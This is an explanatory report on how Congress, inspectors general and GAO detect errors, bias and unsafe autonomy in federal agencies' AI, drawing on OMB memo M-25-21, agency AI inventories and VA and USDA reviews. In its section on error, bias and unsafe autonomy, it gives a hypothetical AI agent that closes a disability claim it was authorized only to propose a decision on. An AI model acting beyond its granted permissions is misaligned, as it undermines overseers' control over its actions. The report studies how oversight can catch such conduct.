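# Can congressional oversight detect errors, bias and unsafe autonomy in federal agencies' AI systems?

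## What tools does Congress have, and what would it mean to detect a fault in an agency's AI?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to select tax returns for audit, match faces, draft medical notes and support military decisions. They had reported 3,611 uses by the April 2026 update of the government-wide list, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on how courts and legislatures can keep expert agencies answerable. The agencies classed 445 of these, about one in eight, as "high-impact", the category for AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. Congress funds the agencies and writes the laws they carry out, but it does not run their software, so it learns how that software behaves through inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, written requests for information, and hearings.

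The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cannot tell a congressional committee how many patients have been harmed by mistakes in medical notes that AI wrote, judging by the *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) from the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and clinicians use them to draft notes and summarize care. VA cannot measure how widely clinicians use the tools, and it does not label notes that AI helped to write, so nobody can find those notes later to check them. OIG searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI, and a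 safety manager may file a report by what happened to the patient without noting that a chat tool was involved.

Agencies may also have lawfully discarded some of the evidence. In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record (Graham, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether the material is a record depends on how the agency later uses it, for example to make a decision. Even material that qualifies may be an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the next version exists. A finished medical note would be kept under that rule, but the prompt and first draft behind it might not, and an investigator would need them to tell the software's mistake from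 the clinician's.

### The four tools

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office inside an agency and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978, now at 5 U.S.C. 401–424, gives IGs their authority. Congress can require a review by statute, and committees and members often ask for one, but IGs otherwise choose their own work. The Act entitles IGs to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents held by outsiders such as contractors. Each review produces a report, usually public, with recommendations, and IGs also send Congress a summary twice a year. An IG cannot order an agency to change a system or switch it off. After the chat-tool review, VA accepted two of VA OIG's three recommendations outright and the other "in principle", and set a target date of April 2027 for all three, ten months after the report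 was published.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency that works for Congress, outside the executive branch. Under title 31 of the US Code, its head, the Comptroller General, evaluates a program when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, and can also start an evaluation without a request. GAO has a statutory right to agency records. If an agency refuses to provide them, the Comptroller General can make a formal demand and then sue, subject to exceptions that are important in practice. GAO produces reports, testimony and recommendations, which, like an IG's, don't bind agencies. Its advantage is that it can examine the same question across many agencies, while an IG is generally limited to one.

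An information request is a letter from members or a committee that asks an agency, or a company that sells to it, for answers or documents. Any member, in the majority or minority, can send one without a vote or an audit team, but it cannot compel a response. A letter from a committee chair carries more weight because a subpoena may follow. The recipient selects what to provide in its written answers, documents and sometimes a briefing. An agency also cannot report what it does not know. If VA had honestly answered the question about harmed patients, it would have said that it had no way to count them.

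Hearings put officials, company executives and outside experts on the record, often under oath. Committees can also subpoena testimony and documents, with authorization from the chair or a committee vote, depending on the committee's rules. A witness who defies a subpoena risks contempt, and one who knowingly lies risks prosecution, though enforcement against executive branch officials is slow and uncertain. A hearing produces a transcript, exhibits and any public promises the witnesses make. On paper, hearings backed by subpoenas are the most forceful of the tools. A subpoena can bring out a test report that an agency would rather withhold, but only if someone ran the test.

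### Error, bias and unsafe autonomy

Different faults in an AI system can leave quite different traces. An error is a wrong output, such as a veteran's medical note that includes an invented symptom or omits a real one. A person who knows the patient can often spot such an error by reading the note.

Bias means outputs that are worse for some groups than for others. In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that Black taxpayers may face audits at higher rates than their share of the population would predict. Tax returns do not ask for race, so the disparity arose without race as an input to the selection software. Each audit might look defensible on its own. This kind of bias appears only when someone compares results across groups, which requires data on group membership that the agency may never have collected.

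Unsafe autonomy is action beyond what the agency authorized the system to do. Suppose a benefits agency authorizes an AI agent, a program that carries out steps by itself, to read disability claims and propose decisions, but the agent closes a claim. Even if the closure was correct, it is a fault because nobody gave the agent the power to close claims. The closed claim looks like any other, so an overseer can detect the fault only by comparing the agent's permissions with an action log, a time-stamped record of what the system was asked, what it did and who approved it.

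### What an overseer can establish

"Detecting a fault" can mean several things, and the VA review illustrates most of them. An overseer may establish only that a system exists and is in use. VA OIG looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared through one internal application and judged 79 of them clinical, which was enough to show that people were using general chat tools for patient care. An overseer may also establish that a safeguard is missing. VA had tested and monitored Ambient AI Scribe, a separate product it was piloting that listens to medical visits and drafts notes. It had not done the same for the chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts asked them for much the same work.

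It is harder to measure how often a system errs. Somebody has to sample its outputs, compare each with the right answer and count the errors. VA OIG did not do this for VA's tools. It cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation, in which 1.5 percent of the output was hallucination (false content that the AI offers as fact). Of those hallucinations, 44 percent were major, meaning that they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. That is about seven major hallucinations per thousand units of output. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of relevant clinical sentences, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. These rates are good grounds for worry, but they describe that study's model and prompts, and VA's own rates could be higher or lower.

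The hardest task is showing that the system caused a particular harm. An investigator must trace the injury to a clinical decision, the decision to a note, and the passage in the note to the AI rather than the clinician. VA's note had no label identifying AI-generated text, so an investigator could not complete the last step.

The inventory shows that a system exists. A compliance finding shows that a required document, test or control is missing. A performance finding concerns what the system does, such as a measured error rate or a harm traced to an output. Neither kind of finding implies the other, because a system with a complete file may still fail one group of users badly, and one with no file may work well.

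Caputo argues that this gap is old. As agencies took on more technical work, their overseers could not redo the experts' analysis, so they came to rely on "procedural proxies", checking that a record and reasons existed instead of reviewing the substance. These proxies take few resources, generalists can apply them, and a missing test is a good reason to look harder at a system. But a member of Congress who learns that a system's impact assessment is incomplete still doesn't know whether the system is hurting people.

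### The rules in M-25-21

A finding of noncompliance requires a rule that the agency broke. For most civilian AI, that rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024. President Trump had already revoked the Biden executive order on AI, but Brookings's *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation did not address what agencies had done under that order. M-25-21 uses a single label, high-impact AI, in place of M-24-10's separate labels for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety.

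AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has a legal, binding, material or significant effect on civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, or similar matters. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use, including patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, fraud detection in government services, and hiring. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. OMB allows a high-impact determination with or without human oversight.

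For high-impact AI, agencies owe seven minimum safeguards:

- testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use;
- an impact assessment that covers purpose, data, effects on civil rights and privacy, and costs, with comments from a reviewer who had no part in development and the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
- monitoring after deployment for declining performance and adverse effects;
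- training for the people who operate the system;
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

An agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data must still test the AI, either by querying the service and observing its output or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that the safeguards were in place, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

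These duties are useful to overseers because pre-deployment tests and monitoring would produce evidence of how a system performs, and an IG or GAO can ask to see the results. But the duties apply only to systems classified as high-impact. VA gave its scribe that classification but not its chat tools, so it had to gather test evidence only for the scribe. Coverage of the three kinds of misbehavior is also uneven. OMB's list of factors that create risk includes inaccurate and discriminatory outputs, but not systems that exceed their permissions. The nearest item is a general one on outputs that contribute to unsafe outcomes.

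The policy allows exceptions to the safeguards for pilots and through waivers. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The same officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, ensure the agency publishes a summary. The procedure does not require anyone to send the waiver to Congress. The officer is also not a disinterested judge, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new policy describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

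Agencies must also compile an AI use case inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the safeguards. The published inventories may be incomplete or inaccurate.

### What has changed since April 2025

OMB has not published a successor to M-25-21, but other directives have changed how it works. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, covers the purchase of large language models, the kind of AI behind chat tools. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with its principles in their contracts and to give users a way to report outputs that violate them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. "Unbiased" here means truthful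 and ideologically neutral, so the reporting channel is not designed to catch a system that serves one group of applicants worse than another.

A more consequential change is in how "high-impact" is interpreted. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed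 the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will plainly affect who gets the job, and can now be used without the safeguards.

OPM's reading is consistent with the text of M-25-21 only if the independent review happens, and staffing cuts raise doubts about whether it does. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported in October that an information technology official at the Agriculture Department had described human review as "untenable". If reviewers have no time to review, the AI's output becomes the basis for the decision, while the agency's file still classes the system as one that needs no testing.

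An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, the order left the legal definitions unchanged for now, so M-25-21 still covers the same systems. But anyone searching agency documents now has to look for both terms.

M-25-21 has never applied to AI that is part of a national security system. Since June 2026, policy for those systems has pushed for faster adoption. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a presidential memorandum to that effect, and FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* adds that the memorandum revoked some Biden-era provisions that the administration regarded as barriers. An overseer who examines a military targeting aid therefore cannot cite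 M-25-21's minimum safeguards and has to measure the aid against other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

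## Do overseers know which AI systems agencies are using?

Overseers learn which AI systems civilian agencies use mainly from the AI use case inventory, which has roughly tripled in size since fiscal year 2022. Auditors still find systems missing from it, and even a complete entry contains little information about how well a system works.

### How an agency makes an entry

Executive Order 13960 created the inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act, which covers planned uses as well as current ones. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), components such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) identify their own AI uses. The department's chief AI officer then reviews them and records a determination, according to the *Glossary* of DHS AI Explorer, a third-party guide to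 the DHS inventory.

An entry covers the tool's purpose and outputs, its stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired), the date it went into operation and the vendor. The agency also labels the tool "high-impact", "not high-impact" or "presumed high-impact but determined not". The last label is for a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has decided to treat as lower-risk. High-impact entries also have fields for the minimum safeguards.

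The rules keep some AI off the public lists. Besides the exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, the 2020 order excludes national security systems, AI research and development, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. That last exclusion probably covered little of consequence in 2020, but it matters more now that software companies add chat assistants to office programs, because an agency can acquire AI through an update without anyone deciding to buy it. DHS also publishes only unclassified, non-sensitive uses, so a tool can be on its internal list and lawfully stay off the public one.

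M-25-21 does not require anyone outside an agency to check its AI inventory against the systems it runs. Internal checks have been weak too. In 2024, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory was not AI. DHS had no step for verifying that entries were correctly labeled, though it has since added one, as GAO recommended. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that a revised DHS policy now lets the chief AI officer, who reviews the entries, waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. Such a waiver cannot lift duties imposed by OMB or statute, but it weakens the department's own check on whether its components meet them.

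### GAO's 2023 review

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, about 200 of which were in operation, and three agencies reported none. NASA and the Commerce Department accounted for more than half of the total. DHS listed 21 uses and the Justice Department listed four.

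Five agencies had supplied complete information for every AI use. The inventories of the other 15 had gaps or mistakes, such as a missing life-cycle stage or no indication of whether the agency could release the entry, and two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO told all 15 to fix their inventories, but some were slow to do so. DHS, for example, submitted its 2023 inventory as proof of progress, but GAO found that gaps remained.

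GAO compared agencies' AI inventories with the government's reporting instructions. This method can reveal blank fields, but not systems that an agency never listed. To find unlisted systems, auditors need a second source to compare with the inventory, such as an internal list, a contract or a survey of employees. Most of the more revealing findings since 2023 have come from auditors who had such a source.

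### Systems missing from the lists

At DHS, the second source was the department's own internal inventory. The DHS inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 use cases, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS had no formal justification on file for excluding them. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* describes wider governance problems, with 20 areas for improvement, including the need for components to follow the department's process for identifying and tracking AI. DHS agreed with the inspector general's findings.

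Three immigrant-rights and legal groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained documents showing that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to an article in Lawfare. The inventory therefore left out nearly half of ICE's tools. Some may have been lawfully omitted as sensitive, but outsiders could not tell whether a given tool had been left out for that reason or through carelessness.

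The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, did not publish an inventory of its AI uses until March 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) found that the agency had not consistently reported those uses. From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials believed they had no AI to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, and they blamed poor documentation and staff turnover. Senator Joni Ernst had already written to SBA in 2024 to ask why it had not listed its AI when officials had said publicly that they used AI to detect loan fraud and screen pandemic relief. The March 2026 inventory contained seven uses, which officials told GAO were "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure,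 GAO Warns* (2026).

That first inventory was incomplete too. In September 2026 SBA's inspector general found that it left out a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Pilots are not exempt from reporting. This one may appear in contracting documents as the "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", for which SBA signed a $300,000 deal with the data-analysis company Palantir in January. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent and OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact.

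SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to collect AI uses from across the agency. Its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that SBA had not met every OMB requirement and said it was building the necessary structures. After GAO's finding, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require SBA to report to Congress each year on its use of AI, according to FedScoop. Another bill would order SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and submit a plan within 45 days. Either bill would make it harder for SBA to leave its AI use unreported, but both would still depend on SBA to find its own systems.

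The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) publishes entries, but many are hard to use. It reported 50 uses for 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. All but one of its high-impact uses run on systems from unnamed vendors. None had completed the required safeguards, although the deadline was still weeks away. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, found the descriptions of outputs "quite vague", with phrases like "search tool" or "chatbot". An overseer who reads "search tool" does not learn what the system searches or what an agent does with the results. Without a vendor's name, the overseer also cannot look up outside tests of the product or ask another agency how well it works.

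The deployment dates are also odd. All three of the FBI's clearly labeled facial recognition entries have deployment dates in 2025, yet GAO had established years earlier that the bureau used such technology. The dates may be correct for those particular products, but then it is unclear what happened to the earlier ones.

### Tools that belong to someone else

For an earlier report, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned or used facial recognition systems. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all of them used systems owned by outsiders, such as state police or private companies. Only one of the fourteen knew which outside systems its employees were using.

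Inventories are poorly suited to catching this kind of use. An investigator who asks a state agency to run a photograph through its facial recognition system may need neither a federal contract nor new software, so nothing prompts headquarters to list the system. An inaccurate match can still lead investigators to the wrong person. GAO therefore recommended that 13 agencies first track which outside systems their employees used and then assess the risks, including inaccurate matches.

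Several agencies have taken steps to track which systems their staff use. The Secret Service added fields to its case-reporting software where staff record the system's name, its owner and the date they used it. These records are far more useful to an overseer than an inventory entry because they connect a system to individual cases. The FBI issued a tracking policy in 2022 and had assessed the risks of several commercial systems by June 2025. The Fish and Wildlife Service gave up its subscription instead.

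As of March 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) still had no tracking mechanism in place, although it had agreed with GAO's recommendation almost five years earlier and an interim Justice Department policy of December 2023 required the department's components to track their use. ATF told GAO that the department had put its final policy on hold, and that ATF would consider its own policy once the department gave direction. GAO rates the tracking recommendation as partially addressed. ATF has also not done the risk assessment that was supposed to follow the tracking. The Drug Enforcement Administration is in the same position.

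GAO had the access it needed and identified the problem correctly. The fix stalled because the decision belonged to the Justice Department. In the meantime, ATF has no dependable list of the outside face-matching systems it uses, so it would have nowhere to start counting if a committee asked how often those systems had produced a false lead.

### What a complete entry leaves out

DHS drew criticism for its omissions in 2025, but in February 2026 GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were much more critical in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in the online journal Just Security. They wrote that DHS and ICE had failed to meet "even the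 minimal transparency standards" that the Trump administration had set, and argued that the inventory lacks the detail the public would need to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

Both judgments can be largely right, because GAO checked whether the required information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford looked at what a reader could learn from it. In its entry for Mobile Fortify, its face-matching app, ICE affirms that monitoring for harm is sufficient but gives no results. The rules do little to make agencies produce better evidence, at least on bias. M-25-21 dropped its predecessor's explicit requirement to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, so an agency may have no figures on this to publish.

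DHS also posted a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for the safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." GAO's finding dates from February, so it does not cover the entries DHS rewrote in July.

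Other uses were in the lower category from the start. ELITE, an ICE tool, extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people. DHS determined that it was not high-impact because officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this kind of defense a fallacy. DHS's reasoning is the same as in OPM's advice on hiring tools. The inventory offers no way to test it, since an entry can state that a human reviews the output without showing how often the reviewer rejects it.

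ICE's entry for "License Plate Capture and Analysis" illustrates what an overseer can learn from the inventory. The January version listed the tool as a high-impact use past the pilot stage, with each safeguard marked as in progress. In July ICE moved it back to pilot status and deleted the safeguard fields, without explaining either change. The entry gave September 2025 as the date the tool became operational.

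An overseer can infer from this that ICE has a tool for reading license plates, that the agency considers the tool's output important to decisions about people's rights or safety, and that ICE had not finished the safeguards by January. ICE had to stop using the tool if it still lacked the safeguards on April 3, unless the tool qualified as an exempt pilot. An overseer comparing the two versions could therefore ask whether ICE cut back its use of the tool to qualify or only changed the label.

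The inventory does not show which of these happened. To find out, an overseer would need the chief AI officer's certification of the pilot, if there is one, and the number of users and searches before and after the change. If the searches did not fall, the "pilot" is the same program under another name. The entry is a good lead on compliance, but it is almost no help in judging performance. It does not show how often the tool misreads a plate, whether officers stopped anyone because of a misreading, or whether the tool works less well on some states' plates. Someone would have to compare a sample of its readings with the photographs to find out.

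Even the basic facts in an entry can be wrong. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews was listed as "pre-deployment" in the January inventory, but the July version gave its starting date as June 2025. For about a year, anyone who relied on the public list would have thought a high-impact tool was not yet in use. Bowman nonetheless praised the corrected entry for naming the vendor and describing the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

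Overseers may also not know whether a system worked, even after an agency retires it. "Hurricane Score" rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE had used it since February 2019 and listed it as retired in July. Wirtschafter could only guess that it had not helped as ICE had hoped. A simple comparison of the scores with who later absconded would show whether the model worked. That comparison is still needed because officers may have relied on the scores for seven years.

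### The agencies' case

Agencies have reasonable explanations for some of these failures. They have much more AI to inventory. GAO cites a count showing that federal AI use more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and it found a roughly ninefold rise in generative AI at selected agencies. The inventory instructions have also changed. The Transportation Department gave GAO an inventory in May 2024 that followed the previous year's instructions, and learned that it would have to update the document. A government shutdown delayed the 2025 inventories. SBA's explanation, that it lost staff and had poor documentation, is plausible for a small agency, but it is also a reason to doubt that SBA knew which AI systems it was using.

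GAO notes that definitions of AI vary, and this causes errors in what agencies report. Agencies have listed ordinary software as AI and left out machine learning. An agency that was only trying to hide its systems would have no reason to list extra ones. But confusion is a weak excuse for omitting facial recognition, which falls within any ordinary definition of AI.

Frequent updates can also make an agency look worse. Many of the contradictions in the DHS inventory came to light because the department published a second version within the year, although OMB requires only one. Bowman gave DHS credit for revisiting the list. An agency that posts once a year and never corrects its inventory gives critics less to compare, so if overseers treat every revision as an admission of error, agencies may publish fewer of them. Overseers could reasonably ask for a dated log of changes with a reason for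 each, which would let them distinguish a correction from a deletion.

Security is the strongest argument for keeping some entries off the public list. A detailed description of a surveillance tool could help the people it is meant to find, and GAO left sensitive material out of the public version of its own facial recognition report. This justifies a shorter public list, but an agency can still give the full list to its inspector general, GAO and the committees that oversee it, with a written reason for each omission. The inspector general found no written reasons for the 66 uses that DHS left out.

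## What do inspectors general find when they examine an AI system?

Inspectors general (IGs) mostly find that controls are missing, such as a test record or a security approval. Between May and September 2026, IGs reported on AI at VA, the Agriculture Department (USDA) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and almost all of their results were compliance findings. The IG who oversees the IRS has also tested one of its chatbots directly. That audit counted how often the chatbot failed, which the other reviews did not do.

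### The usual method

An IG's team starts with an objective and a set of criteria, meaning the laws, OMB memoranda and agency regulations that apply to the program. It asks the agency for documents, interviews the officials in charge and often picks a sample of cases to study closely. A typical finding covers what the rule requires, what the team found, why the two differ and what harm could follow. The agency reads a draft and replies in writing, and the IG publishes the reply with the report.

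USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) found AI running without authorization. A departmental regulation requires an official to authorize each information technology system before it goes into operation. The inspectors blamed an approach that put adoption ahead of security and governance. They wrote that the technology "could be vulnerable" but did not report a break-in.

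Inspectors general often use conditional wording in these reviews. The VA Office of Inspector General wrote that limited oversight of VA's chat tools "could lead to significant and preventable patient safety errors". Reviewers who work from documents and interviews can establish that a control is missing, but they have to infer the consequences.

The two reviews contain little information about what the systems produced. Agencies sometimes withhold documents from inspectors general, but neither IG reported this, so refused access does not explain the lack of such information.

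### VA's chat tools

VA's healthcare inspectors began reviewing VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat on October 14, 2025. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VA's technology office and in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics. A government shutdown stopped their work from October 20 to November 12. By December 10, after about five weeks of work, they had learned enough to warn VHA before finishing the review.

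That warning was VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum of a few pages published on January 15, 2026. The inspectors found that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA's chief AI officer and the acting director of VHA's National AI Institute, an office with a staff of three, were driving VHA's work on AI through an informal partnership. Neither team had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the chat tools. The lack of a formal process and the lack of coordination are both compliance findings.

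The final report followed on June 11, 2026. Its best evidence about how clinicians use the tools came from an application that two VHA employees had built for colleagues to share prompts. VA OIG examined 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical. Of those 79, 56 were for generating clinical notes, 17 were for summaries and six were for other purposes.

The sample does not show how common clinical use is, because people who upload prompts are probably more enthusiastic about the tools than their colleagues. VA could not supply a better figure. The closest was a count of 10,997 active users over 90 days in an online forum about VA GPT, which measures interest in the tool more than clinical use. This part of the review establishes only that clinical use exists, and makes no finding on compliance or performance.

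The inspectors sorted the prompts but did not report running them or checking the answers, and their report relies on an outside study for error rates. They could probably have run a small test. Their team of four included a physician, and they used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other documents, checking its output against the originals. Testing the clinical prompts would also have required realistic patient records and an agreed account of what a correct note should contain. That work is slow, and the results would have applied only to the prompts tested, not to the notes already in veterans' files. But Congress would have learned something about VA's own tools from even a few dozen checked notes.

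### The search-engine comparison

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine, and they stressed each user's responsibility. The comparison determined which rules applied, because AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. A doctor who uses a search engine gets a list of links, reads some of the pages and makes up her own mind, so the list is hardly the basis for a treatment. If doctors use a chat tool the same way, it is not high-impact and the safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply to it.

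VA OIG called the analogy between chat tools and search engines flawed. A search engine finds pages that already exist, while a chat tool turns its source material into new text, such as a draft record entry made from the transcript of a visit. The analogy was also odd because neither of VA's tools could search the web at the time of the review. VHA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

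VA classes Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact. This makes the comparison harder to defend, because a clinician can get much the same note by pasting the transcript of a visit into VA GPT and asking for one.

VA's leaders had a reasonable argument. A general-purpose tool has no single use to classify, and one of them said that VA GPT and Copilot Chat "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". M-25-21 also tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. One leader took the guidance to mean that VA should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant leaving it to the clinician using the tool.

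But VA tested the scribe even though clinicians are responsible for its notes too. VA also ran presentations and training on generative AI in health care, and its staff drafted and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. This weakens any claim by VA that the chat tools are not meant for medical notes.

VA had not classified the two chat tools as high-impact, so by its own classification it had not broken the testing rule. VA OIG recommended that VHA evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools. This is best read as a compliance finding about the classification, which VA based on its description of the products rather than on how clinicians used them. The inspectors noticed the problem because they looked at prompts. They would have missed both tools if they had started from VA's list of high-impact systems and checked each one for missing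 tests.

### Why an empty search is weak evidence

The inspectors' only direct check for harm was a search of the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found no mention of AI, but an AI mistake would have shown up only if a clinician had noticed it, realized that an AI tool had written the passage, filed a report and named AI in it. Without labels, a clinician can hardly tell that AI wrote part of a colleague's note.

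Such a search can easily find nothing even when AI has contributed to many incidents. Suppose AI-written notes contributed to 100 incidents in a year, staff reported one in ten of them, and one in ten of those reports mentioned AI. On average, there would be one report a year that mentioned AI, and in more than a third of years there would be none. VA has no way to find out the real numbers.

VA OIG identified no injured veteran and no faulty note, so the empty search does not suggest that the tools have harmed patients, either. It did make another compliance finding, that VA's reporting system was not set up to detect AI as a cause. The patient safety center's lead for AI acknowledged this to the inspectors: "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

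A label would help because no one would have to recognize AI's role at the time. An investigator could list every patient with an AI-assisted note and compare that list with the safety reports, whatever cause the reports gave. Clinicians could also check a random sample of the labeled notes.

### What the VA review changed

VA began responding to the January memorandum before the final report was issued. In 2025, the patient safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system with VHA, to add AI to the drop-down list of causes, but no formal decision had followed. After the memorandum, VA worked with the agency to make AI-related reporting possible, and the center planned to add an AI category in a forthcoming update. VA also gave the center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center planned to teach staff to report AI-related events, and it saw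 a need to recognize AI as a contributing factor in root cause analysis, the inquiry into why an incident happened.

This was a useful result for a few pages and some interviews. Without measuring any outputs, the inspectors found that the people who introduced the tools were not working with the people who track medical errors, and VA started to fix that within months. An AI category will also make future searches of the system more informative, although staff will still have to recognize AI's part in an incident before they can select the category.

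In its formal reply, VHA promises that a workgroup will write guidance on clinical use of general-purpose tools, covering performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use. The target date is April 2027, 18 months after the review opened. If VHA carries out the performance assessments, they could produce the error rates that the review lacks.

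VA OIG explained that VA cannot readily investigate AI-related incidents without a way to tag or trace AI-written records, but it did not include creating one in its three recommendations. VHA mentioned "transparency mechanisms" in its reply but did not specify them. VA could therefore satisfy all three recommendations and still be unable to find those records.

### Missing authorizations at USDA

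USDA's inspectors had the narrower objective of determining whether the department had put the required cybersecurity controls on its AI. They worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and covered all 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory. Seventy-three had no authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's security database, so seven of the 82 uses had both the authorization and the required documents.

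This is an alarming security result because, for most of USDA's AI, no accountable official had reviewed the protections and accepted the remaining risk. But this compliance finding has little bearing on whether the AI gives right answers, since authorization is mainly about preventing intrusions and data leaks. The count also uses an older list, because USDA did not publish its 2025 inventory until January 2026, when most of the fieldwork was over.

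Another result in the same inspection matters more for error and bias. The team picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested that they might be high-impact, and asked for evidence that USDA had considered whether they were. USDA OIG found that the department's technology office had not performed or documented the reviews. The inspectors could not establish that anyone had classified these uses, whereas VA officials had made a classification, though a doubtful one. Without a classification, nobody knows which systems need testing. This too is a compliance finding, and it covers only those eight uses because the team chose them by judgment and not at random.

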